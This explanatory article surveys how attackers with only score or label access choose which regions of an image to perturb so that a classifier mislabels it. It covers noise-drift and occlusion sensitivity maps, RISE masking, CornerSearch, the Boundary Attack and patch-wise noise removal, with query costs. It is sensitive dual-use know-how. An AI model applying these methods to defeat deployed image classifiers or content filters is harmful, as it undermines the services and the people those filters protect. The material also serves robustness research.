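# Choosing where to attack an image by measuring how a classifier's output responds to local noise

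## The problem of where to disturb an image

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "banana" or "stop sign". Small, well-chosen changes to a picture of a banana can make the label wrong even though a person still sees a banana. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an input that stays close to the original, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker.

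An attacker has to decide which pixels to change and what to change them to. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every attack limited to a few pixels as a search over both choices. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which pixels matter, but one who can only submit images and read the outputs has to find out by experiment, disturbing one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the output changes. These measurements form a sensitivity map, which is used on the assumption that the parts where a little noise changes the output most are the parts worth attacking.

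### From pixels to probabilities

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each input is then a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function from that list to a second list with one number per class. The network first produces a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, zₘ into probabilities:

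pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If noise raises only the second logit, from 1 to 2, the first class's probability falls to 0.47 even though its own logit is unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A fall in one class's probability may therefore mean only that another class's logit has risen.

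Softmax also shrinks the effect of logit changes when the classifier is nearly certain. With logits of 10, 0 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.9999, and cutting its logit to 8 lowers that only to 0.9993. An attacker who reads logits would notice the change, but one who reads probabilities rounded to two decimals would not.

### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds when the label becomes anything other than the original class, the one the model gave the clean image. A targeted attack succeeds only when the label becomes the target class, which the attacker picked beforehand. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives the usual way to express each goal as a number to minimize. For an untargeted attack, it is the original class's score minus the best score among the other classes. For a targeted attack, it is the best score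 among the other classes minus the target's score. Either number turns negative when the attack succeeds. In the three-class example, the untargeted margin is 0.67 − 0.24, or about 0.42 using unrounded scores, and the margin for a targeted attack aiming for the third class is larger, at about 0.58.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner point out that anyone who can run a targeted attack can also produce an untargeted one by trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original image. The two goals can also require different maps of the same image, since the regions that support the original class may not be the ones where the target class's score is easiest to raise.

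Most experiments start from images that the model classifies correctly, so that the original class and the true class are the same. Including misclassified images would make attacks look more effective than they are. Carlini and Wagner note that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attack that can choose its easiest target needs no change to the 20% of images the classifier already gets wrong.

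### What the attacker can see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by whether they need the model's gradients, its scores, or only its final decision.

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each of the 150,528 input values. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but the gradient is the part relevant to choosing a location.

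An attacker with score access receives only class probabilities or logits from the model. To measure the effect of a small change to an image, the attacker submits the image with and without the change and subtracts one set of scores from the other.

Many papers call label-only access the decision-based or hard-label setting. In its strict form, which *GuidedRay* (2026) describes, each submission returns only the top label, and the attacker has no logits, confidence scores, architecture or training data. Disturbing one small part of a clean image usually leaves the label unchanged, so comparing labels usually doesn't show how much that part affects the output. Dashtbani and colleagues explain that attackers in this setting mostly start with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then work back towards the original while the wrong label holds.

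Real services fall between these categories. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) described Google's Cloud Vision service as returning scores that covered only a few top classes and did not add up to one. Photo-tagging apps attached labels without scores. A truncated list makes it harder to build a sensitivity map, because the class under observation can drop off the list partway through. Some attackers who lack the real model's gradients use those of a substitute model instead. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines a pixel ranking obtained this way with the real model's outputs.

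### Why queries are scarce

An attacker makes one query each time they submit an image to the model and read its output. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for attacks without inside access to the model.

Ilyas and colleagues give slow responses, rate limits and money as part of the reason. Their example is Clarifai, a company that sold access to an image filter. It charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) adds the risk of detection, which grows with every near-identical picture sent from the same account. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes label-only attacks for treating all queries alike, when some answers can cause the attacker more trouble than others. For instance, an upload that trips a content filter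 might draw attention where a harmless one would not.

To represent the practical limits on querying a classifier, experiments set a query budget, which is a fixed maximum number of queries per image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as failed if it has not succeeded when the budget runs out. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the budget. The number of steps in an algorithm does not determine how many queries it uses, since a single step may take several.

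### How large a disturbance is

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could simply swap the picture for another one. Papers set the limit with a norm, a single number for the size of the change. For a list of changes v, Carlini and Wagner give the general formula

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the sum of the absolute changes (L1), and with p = 2 it gives the straight-line distance (L2). As p grows, the result approaches the largest single change (L-infinity). L0 counts the changed entries and is named like the others, though it does not come from the formula. For localised attacks, the share of the image's area that changed is often the easiest measure to interpret.

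Suppose a greyscale image has 10 by 10 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Change A shifts each pixel in a 2 by 2 block by 0.5. Change B shifts all 100 pixels by 0.1.

| Measure | Change A (small block) | Change B (whole picture) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 100 |
| L1 | 2 | 10 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of area | 4% | 100% |

A and B are the same size under L2. An L-infinity limit of 0.2 allows B and forbids A, while an L0 limit of ten pixels does the reverse. Whether location is a problem therefore depends partly on the norm. Under an L-infinity limit alone, the attacker may change every pixel, and a map of sensitive regions only helps in deciding where to use queries first. Under a limit on L0 or area, the attacker has to leave most of the image unchanged, and a bad choice of location wastes the limited changes allowed.

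Conventions for counting changed entries differ. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, whereas Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) count each colour value separately in *RLGPA*. A fully altered square of 16 by 16 pixels therefore has an L0 of 256 under the first convention and 768 under the second. Divided by the total for a 224 by 224 picture, counted the same way, both come to 0.51%.

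The limits in common use are far from equivalent. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested models under bounds of 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2, 75 for L1 and 100 pixels for L0. A change that uses the whole L-infinity allowance on all 150,528 values has an L2 size of about 6.1 and an L1 size of about 2,360, well over both of the corresponding bounds. Changing a single 16 by 16 square from black to white exceeds all four bounds, so work on localised attacks tends to fix the size of the altered area and let the pixels inside it take any value. None of these distances closely matches what people perceive as similar, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric does so perfectly.

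### Three things called a patch

The word "patch" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because papers use it for three different objects.

In one sense, a "patch" is a piece of the image whose influence the attacker measures as a unit. *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way, but "region" is clearer. The attacker chooses the region's size and shape. It can be a grid square or a superpixel, which is a group of adjoining pixels of similar colour that a segmentation algorithm finds.

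An adversarial patch is a pattern that the attacker puts on the image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced it as a sticker that anyone could print and place in a scene, in contrast to the faint changes across every pixel that most earlier work had used. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the result as

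x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ

where x is the clean picture, p is a mask with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, δ is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask carries the decision about location and the pattern carries the decision about values. Brown and colleagues trained their pattern over random positions, rotations and sizes so that it would work wherever it landed, which takes the question of location away. It comes back as soon as the attacker wants a smaller pattern, or one made for a single picture.

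Another unit is the token, which is defined by the model. A vision transformer is a classifier that cuts its input into fixed squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of squares as N = HW/P² for an image of H by W pixels and squares of side P. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel squares therefore has 196 tokens. The model flattens each square into 768 numbers, maps them to a vector and adds information about the square's position.

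The measured region, the token and the adversarial patch can coincide, and often do in experiments, when an attacker measures 16 by 16 regions on the token grid and fills one of them with the patch. They can also be misaligned. Croce and Hein compared 196 positions where an adversarial patch covers exactly one token with 169 positions where it sits on a crossing of the grid and covers a quarter of each of four tokens. If the patch can be offset by any whole number of pixels, there are 209 × 209 = 43,681 positions. Even small offsets can hurt the attack. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) explains that shifting a pattern made to fill one token by a single pixel breaks the pattern, because it no longer lines up with the token boundaries. An attacker without inside access may not know the token size.

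### How many places there are to look

Finding the smallest set of pixels that changes the label is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Zhou and colleagues observe that an attacker with a limited number of queries has to stop long before trying every combination.

Wang and colleagues calculate the size of the search. Even if each input value may only go up or down by one fixed amount, a 224 by 224 colour image has 2^150,528 possible patterns of change, a number with more than 45,000 digits. Working through the pixels one at a time, and trying all eight combinations of up and down for each pixel's three colour values, reduces this to 224 × 224 × 8 = 401,408 queries for a single pass, which is still more than most query budgets allow.

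Grouping pixels shrinks the problem much further. *DeepSearch* (2019) explains that changing input values separately takes at least one query per value in every round, while changing each block as a unit takes one query per block. A 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 input values but only 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. At Clarifai's 2018 price, testing each value once, plus one query for the untouched picture, would have cost about $361, while testing each square once would have cost 47 cents.

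There are about 1.8 × 10^16 ways to pick ten squares out of 196, which is too many to test exhaustively. Picking the same number of pixels (2,560) individually would allow far more combinations, a number with some 4,400 digits. A sensitivity map avoids testing combinations by measuring each square alone and assuming that squares which matter singly also matter together. This assumption can fail if, for example, two squares each show half of a dog's face and either half is enough for the label. Disturbing one square then has no effect, even though disturbing both changes the output substantially. Checking every pair for such cases would take 19,110 queries.

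Wang and colleagues point out that searching an image in coarse squares allows only a strict subset of the changes open to a pixel-by-pixel search, so even unlimited queries cannot guarantee the best result. This objection is strongest against attacks that move all the pixels of a square in the same direction. An attacker can also use the squares only to choose where to work and then set the pixels inside them one by one, so that the squares restrict only the outline of the area.

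There are three ways to measure what a region contributes to a prediction. The first is to add noise to one region of a clean image and measure its drift, the change in a class's probability while everything else stays fixed. The second, used in occlusion maps, is to cover the region with a flat colour, which shows how much the prediction relied on what was there. The third, used by Shi and colleagues, is to take a noisy image that the model already misclassifies, remove the noise from one region, and check whether the model still gives the wrong label.

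## Measuring sensitivity by adding noise or covering a region

An attacker with score access follows the same steps whether the alteration is noise or a flat colour:

1. Submit the clean image x and record the probability p_t(x) of the class of interest, t.
2. Divide the image into n regions and pick one, region i.
3. Alter region i, leave every other pixel as it was, and submit the result.
4. Subtract the clean probability from the new one.
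5. If the alteration is random, repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise until there are r draws, then combine the r differences into one score.
6. Do the same for every other region. The n scores form the sensitivity map.

With noise, the difference in step 4 is the drift:

D_i = p_t(x + m_i ⊙ noise) − p_t(x)

The mask m_i is 1 inside region i and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it confines the noise to that region. In a targeted attack, t is the target class and the attacker wants positive drift, while in an untargeted attack, t is usually the original class and the attacker wants negative drift. If the service returns the probability of every class, maps for a thousand possible targets take no more queries than a map for one.

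Noise can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, so the attacker has to clip them before submitting the image. After clipping, even noise that averages zero darkens a pure white region, because its pixels can't get any brighter.

### Combining the draws into one score

Three statistics of the r drifts are useful. The mean is their sum divided by r. The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared drift, so it ignores signs. The maximum is the largest drift.

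Suppose an attacker takes four draws in each of two regions:

| Region | Drifts | Mean | RMS | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | +0.01, +0.01, +0.01, +0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

B ranks first by the mean, while A ranks first by the other two measures. The squared RMS equals the squared mean plus the variance of the draws. A's squared RMS comes entirely from the variance, while B's comes entirely from the mean.

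The mean suits an attacker who will fill the region with more random noise of the same kind, because it predicts the typical result. Most attackers later search for a good pattern inside the region, and the RMS is usually a better guide for them. Noise in region A moves the output by 0.03 in either direction, and an attacker who controls the noise can keep the patterns that move the output the right way. If the noise is weak enough for the output to respond in proportion, reversing the noise reverses the change in output. The mean then tends to zero in every region, and the RMS is proportional to the length of the gradient inside the region.

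The RMS doesn't show whether the target's probability rose or fell. A region where every draw lowers that probability by 0.03 gets the same score as region A, although none of those draws helped the attack. Checking the mean as well reveals such cases and requires no extra draws.

The maximum suits an attacker who will keep the best draw and build on it. It rises with the number of draws, so it is comparable only between regions that had the same number of draws. For normally distributed drifts with mean zero and standard deviation s, the expected maximum is about 1.0s after 4 draws, 1.5s after 10 and 2.5s after 100. Taking the maximum over positions raises the result in a similar way. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) records the largest fall in the true class's probability over all positions of an adversarial patch. Averaged over images, this fall was 0.60 for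 one patch of 25 by 25 pixels and 0.62 for another. An attacker who picks a position blindly should expect a smaller fall.

The number of draws needed depends on the statistic. If individual drifts have a standard deviation of 0.03, the mean of ten draws has a standard error of about 0.0095, nearly as large as region B's mean. Reducing that error to a tenth would take 1,000 draws. The RMS is easier to estimate. If the drifts are normally distributed around zero, its relative error after ten draws is about 22%.

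Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used ten random replacements for each region and saw no significant difference when they used more. But their regions overlapped heavily, and they averaged the results at each pixel. This averaging removes much of the noise that would remain with a grid of separate squares.

### Reading probabilities, logits or margins

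Noise effects are hard to see in probabilities near 0, just as they are near 1. Suppose noise raises one class's logit by 1 and leaves the others alone. If the class started at a probability of 0.5, it rises to about 0.73, but if it started at 0.001, it rises only to about 0.0027. The first increase is about 135 times the second, although the logit changed by the same amount.

This matters most for targeted attacks, since the target class usually starts near zero on a clean image. With one noise draw per region, the squeezing doesn't change the ranking of regions if only the target's logit changes, because every region starts from the same probability and a larger rise in the logit still gives a larger drift. But the drifts can be so small that they are lost to rounding. Averaging over several draws also introduces a bias. From a starting probability of 0.001, raising the logit by 1 adds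 0.0017 and lowering it by 1 subtracts only 0.0006, so two draws that cancel in logits leave a positive mean drift in probability.

Converting probabilities to log-odds removes the squeezing. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and raising one class's logit by 1 raises its natural log-odds by 1, whatever the starting value. Zintgraf and colleagues score regions using log-odds with logarithms to base 2. They subtract the altered value from the clean one, so a positive score means the region supported the class. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would give an infinite score, so they first replace each p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K is the number of classes.

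Measuring the logit directly also avoids saturation, but a single logit doesn't show how the scores of competing classes change. Zintgraf and colleagues saw this limitation with a photograph of an elephant whose three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Maps based on the values before softmax looked alike for all three because each class relied on the same features. The maps based on the values after softmax differed, and they showed that the classifier used the ears to distinguish between the three classes.

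An attacker who ranks regions by the target's logit alone can choose one where noise raises the original class's logit just as much. Suppose the clean logits are 6 for the original class, 1 for the target and 3 for a third class. Noise in region C raises the original and target logits by 1 each, so the gap between them stays at 5. Noise in region D lowers the original logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the gap falls to 4.

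| Change in | Region C | Region D |
|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | +1 | 0 |
| Target's probability | +0.0002 | +0.0095 |
| Target's logit minus its best rival's | 0 | +1 |

The logit ranks C first, although altering C brings the target no closer to being the predicted class. The probability and the margin in the last row both rank D first. The margin is the most direct measure of progress, because the label changes when it crosses zero. But the target's highest-scoring rival can change. Once the original class has fallen below the third class, lowering it further doesn't improve the margin, and a region that scored well earlier stops being useful.

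Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, calculate the margin from probabilities, and this version still saturates. If the service returns unrounded softmax outputs, the attacker can instead calculate the logit margin without access to the logits, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

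### Occlusion maps

Researchers covered parts of images to explain classifiers before attackers used the method. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs to test whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They recorded the probability of the correct class and the top label at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the top label to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The region that most strongly activates a feature is therefore not always the one that most affects the output.

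Later versions record the change in score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) subtracts the score with the region covered from the original score and keeps the sign. Covering some areas raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those areas contained evidence for a competing class. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses the relative drop, 1 − p_covered/p_clean. Within one image, this ranks regions in the same order as the plain difference because p_clean is constant. The rankings can differ across images, since drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.2 are both relative drops of one third, but the plain differences are 0.3 and 0.1.

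Noise was first used in this line of work to cover part of an image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits Zhou and colleagues with replacing the grey square with a square of random pixel values in 2014. Their square overwrites the pixels beneath it, whereas the noise in the drift formula is added to the picture and, at moderate strength, leaves the content recognizable.

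### Choosing the alteration

The main choices when adding noise are its distribution and its strength. Uniform noise between −a and a never exceeds a in magnitude, which suits an attacker working under an L-infinity limit. Gaussian noise is mostly small but has no fixed bound. It is easy to mismatch the strengths of the two, because uniform noise with a = 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058. If the noise is too weak, rounding the classifier's outputs hides its effect. Very strong noise destroys the region's content, so it is effectively another way of covering the region.

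Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, note that an important region can receive a low score if it already matches the constant colour used to cover it. For example, a black fill barely changes a black cat. A fill value of zero is black if the network takes values from 0 to 1, but it is the average colour if the network first subtracts the training average, as Zeiler and Fergus's did.

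*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own mean colour hid less from the classifier than filling them all with any single colour. The problem grew as the superpixels got smaller, since small ones are already nearly uniform. Blur has a similar weakness. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) chose not to remove evidence by blurring small regions, because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and what the blur leaves behind.

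Random replacements can look more natural. Zintgraf and colleagues tried copying the same area from other images and sampling new pixel values from a normal distribution that depended on the surrounding pixels. The second method gave maps that were more concentrated on the object. With this method, a region scores highly only if it matters to the class and its content is hard to predict from the surrounding pixels. This is useful for an explanation but less clearly useful for an attacker, who may be able to do a lot of damage in a predictable region.

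The values used to fill a covered region can reverse which parts of an image appear important. Schlegel and Hänsch tested five replacements on a network that separates water from dry land in satellite radar images. Filling squares with the darkest value in the image made dry land look more important than water. When they deleted regions starting with those ranked most important, the network's accuracy hardly fell at first. In scenes with little water, it dropped only after 85% to 95% of the regions were deleted. Shuffling the pixels inside each square highlighted the shoreline instead.

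They also tried deleting regions with Gaussian noise, and the network labelled the noisy areas as water whatever had been there. Water is dark in these images and the network has only two classes, so almost any fill resembles one of them. The effect is probably weaker with a thousand classes and ordinary photographs. Even so, checking a map with a second fill is safer than relying on one.

### The objection that covered images are unnatural

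A photograph with a black square in it is unlike most of what the classifier saw in training, so the output may change because of the square itself rather than because something important is missing. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16 by 16 squares in images given to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As they blacked out more squares, its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. The label changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first.

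They then made maps with eight fill colours using LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the results. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked highest under different colours matched barely more often than random choices would. Vision transformers can avoid this problem because the experimenter can drop a region's tokens instead of filling the region in. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also argues for dropping tokens, and includes noise and blur among the fills that can distort a convolutional network's predictions.

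This objection matters less for attackers than for people who want explanations. If a black square changes the output, the attacker can use that, whatever the reason. The attacker needs the score to predict how the region will respond to the final pattern, so the probe should resemble the planned attack. Small added noise is a sensible probe for a faint perturbation, while a flat or random fill is better for a visible adversarial patch. An attacker with only query access can't drop tokens, because that requires changing how the model runs.

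The amount covered matters too. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50's predictions became largely irrelevant to the image once a quarter of it was black, whereas one square out of 196 is about 0.5% of the image. Their evidence is therefore more of a problem for methods that cover many regions at once, though it still counts against treating zeros as neutral. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) fill squares with zeros and rank them by how much a model's text answer changes. They use zeros on the grounds that these add no artefacts.

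### Probing single pixels

The smallest region is one pixel. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the classifier wrong. They picked pixels at random, replaced each with an extreme value and checked the result, which requires access only to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, nearly 80% of the pixels they tried were critical at the strongest setting. This is weak evidence about real services, because the values were far outside the range of a valid image. On the larger ImageNet images, they had to change random sets of 50 pixels at a time.

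Their second attack keeps the final image within the valid range by choosing pixels more carefully, and it needs the classifier's probability for the correct class. It first probes a random 10% of the pixels, one at a time, which takes about 5,000 queries for a 224 by 224 image. It then alters the few pixels that lowered the probability most, and in the next round it probes only small squares around them.

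Two features of the design also apply to larger regions. The probe can be much stronger than the attack's final change, so the response can be easy to measure even if the final change is hard to see. The attack also repeats the measurement after every change, which captures some interactions between pixels that a map of the clean image misses. On ImageNet, it altered about 0.5% of the pixels on average, and these partly overlapped with the pixels ranked highest by gradient.

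Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests every pixel instead of probing at random. Its CornerSearch attack sets each pixel in turn to the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. For each resulting image, it subtracts the original class's logit from that of each other class. Sorting these differences ranks the single-pixel changes separately for every possible target class, using the same set of queries for all the rankings.

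CornerSearch then combines changes from the top N of a ranking, choosing the change ranked i with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, the first change has a 1.99% chance on each pick and the hundredth has a 0.01% chance. This favours changes that worked well alone, but the attack also tries many combinations because the best individual changes may not work well together.

The rankings were informative. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.56% of images and needed a median of two pixels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 93.26% of 89 images, with a median of 50 pixels out of 50,176. SparseFool, an attack with white-box access, succeeded on all 89 but needed a median of 101 pixels. SparseFool was also about 55 times faster, because CornerSearch must test every pixel before trying any combinations.

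### Averaging over random masks

Covering one region at a time misses evidence that two regions share, like the two halves of the dog's face. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, deals with this by hiding many regions at once, in random combinations. A region's score is the average output over the masks that keep it visible:

S(i) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(i) = 1 ]

Here f is the probability of the chosen class and M is a random mask, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws N of them and estimates the score as

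S(i) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M(i)])) × Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(i)

The sum is over the outputs for the masks that kept region i visible. Dividing it by N · E[M(i)], the expected number of masks that keep the region visible, gives an average.

Take an image with three regions: the left half of the dog's face, the right half and the background. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if it can see either half of the face and 0.1 if it can see neither. Each region stays visible with probability 0.5, and the attacker draws four masks:

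| Mask | Left half | Right half | Background | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | hidden | visible | 0.9 |
| 2 | hidden | hidden | visible | 0.1 |
| 3 | hidden | visible | hidden | 0.9 |
| 4 | visible | visible | hidden | 0.9 |

The divisor is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The left half scores (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9, the right half also scores 0.9, and the background scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Covering one region at a time would have given all three a score of zero.

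Four masks are too few for a reliable score. Averaged over all eight possible masks, the background scores 0.7. Any irrelevant region would get this same score, which is the average output over all masks, so only differences between scores are informative. Dividing by the expected number of masks that keep a region visible, rather than the actual number, adds more noise. If three of the four masks had kept the left half visible, its score would have been 1.35, which is impossible for an average probability. Dividing by the actual number avoids this.

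Petsiuk and colleagues draw RISE's masks on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and shift them by a random amount. They don't mask pixels independently because scattered changes to single pixels can themselves act as an adversarial attack. RISE hides half the image on average, so the objection about unnatural inputs applies to it more than to covering a single square, though the soft edges should help.

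To test the maps, they removed pixels from the highest-scoring down and measured the area under the curve of the class's probability. A smaller area means the probability fell faster. On ResNet-50 the area was 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for a sliding 64-by-64-pixel square. This test is close to an untargeted attack that blanks out pixels, so the result is encouraging for attackers, but it doesn't show how well either map would guide an optimized pattern. In *SPARC*, Ho, Nguyen and Le apply the same estimator to superpixels to guide an attack.

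How the masks are sampled may matter more than the scoring formula. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) compared four formulas, including those of RISE and LIME, under the same conditions. Changing the formula had little effect on the quality of the maps, while changing how the image was divided and how the masks were sampled had a large effect.

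### What a map costs

With n regions and r noise draws per region, a map takes 1 + n × r queries, including one for the clean image. For 196 regions and 10 draws, that is 1,961 queries. If the model is deterministic, a fixed fill gives the same result every time, so one query per region is enough and the total falls to 197. RISE needs N queries, one per mask, regardless of the number of regions, but smaller regions require more masks for the same precision.

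These are the costs for one 224 by 224 picture, assuming that sliding squares stay within its edges:

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| 196 squares, one fixed fill | 197 |
| 64 by 64 square moved 8 pixels at a time | 442 |
| 196 squares, 10 noise draws each | 1,961 |
| RISE on ResNet-50 | 8,000 |
| Every pixel in eight colours (Croce and Hein) | 401,409 |
| 10 by 10 square at every position, 10 draws each (Zintgraf and colleagues) | 462,251 |

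The last two maps need more queries than most query budgets allow. Among the others, the main tradeoff is between detail and precision. For example, 1,961 queries are also enough to test 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels with 40 draws each. This halves the standard error of each mean if the drifts vary as much as before, but leaves the attacker only a quarter as many squares to choose from.

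## Measuring sensitivity by removing noise from a misclassified image

An attacker who sees only labels can't calculate drift, but can still measure sensitivity by removing noise from one region of an image that the model already misclassifies. If the label stays wrong, the noise in that region was unnecessary.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first label-only attack that worked on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack. An untargeted attack starts from random pixel values that the model doesn't assign to the original class. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class. The attacker then repeats four steps:

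1. Draw a random change for every pixel, and scale the whole change to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original image.
2. Adjust the result so that it lies as far from the original as before. This is a sideways step.
3. Move a small fraction ε of the way towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

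The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the boundary between the right and wrong labels is nearly flat, about half of all sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. The attack therefore reduces δ, the size of the sideways steps, when the share that do so is well below 50%, and raises it when the share is close to 50% or above. It adjusts ε in a similar way and has converged when ε reaches zero.

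The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those from attacks with white-box access. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another gradient attack. The Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, but much of the visible progress came early. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a dalmatian, and after about 10,000 queries people would have seen only the original cat.

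Part of the inefficiency comes from step 3. If z is the current noise, meaning the difference between the current image and the original, the step gives

z_new = (1 − ε) z

Uniform shrinking removes the same share of noise from every pixel, and the random sideways step doesn't favour any region. Suppose one square must keep 90% of its noise for the image to stay misclassified, and the other squares need none. Uniform shrinking then stalls once a tenth of the noise is gone, unless the sideways steps happen to produce a better pattern.

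*Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling* (Shi, Han and Tian, 2020) describes an attack called CAB, which makes larger random changes where the current noise is already large and steers away from directions that have failed. This works best if the current noise already reflects which pixels matter. Random starting noise has about the same strength everywhere, so CAB instead starts from an adversarial example made on a substitute model. The paper also describes an earlier method, Whey, which removes noise in groups of pixels but tends to get stuck after several steps.

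### How much noise a region must keep

Shi and colleagues made the region the unit of removal in Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. They begin with a definition of sensitivity for a misclassified image x + z. Multiply the noise inside one rectangle by a number κ between 0 and 1, and leave the noise elsewhere alone:

z̃ = κz inside the region, and z̃ = z outside it

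The region's sensitivity, Sens, is the smallest share κ of its noise that the region can keep while the model still misclassifies x + z̃. A Sens of 0 means all of the region's noise can be removed without bringing back the original class, and a Sens of 1 means even a slight reduction brings it back.

Binary search finds this value using only labels, and each query halves the range. For example, if Sens is 0.3, the attacker's first try, κ = 0.5, gives a wrong label, so Sens is at most 0.5. Trying 0.25 brings back the original class, so Sens is between 0.25 and 0.5. Trying 0.375 gives a wrong label again, so Sens is between 0.25 and 0.375.

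The search assumes that the label switches only once as the noise shrinks. If the model instead misclassifies the image for κ above 0.6, gets it right between 0.2 and 0.6, and misclassifies it again below 0.2, the true Sens is 0. But the search settles on 0.6 because its first test, at 0.5, returns the original class. CAB relies on a weaker assumption, that random points farther from the original are more likely to be misclassified. This can be true on average and still fail along the line a binary search follows.

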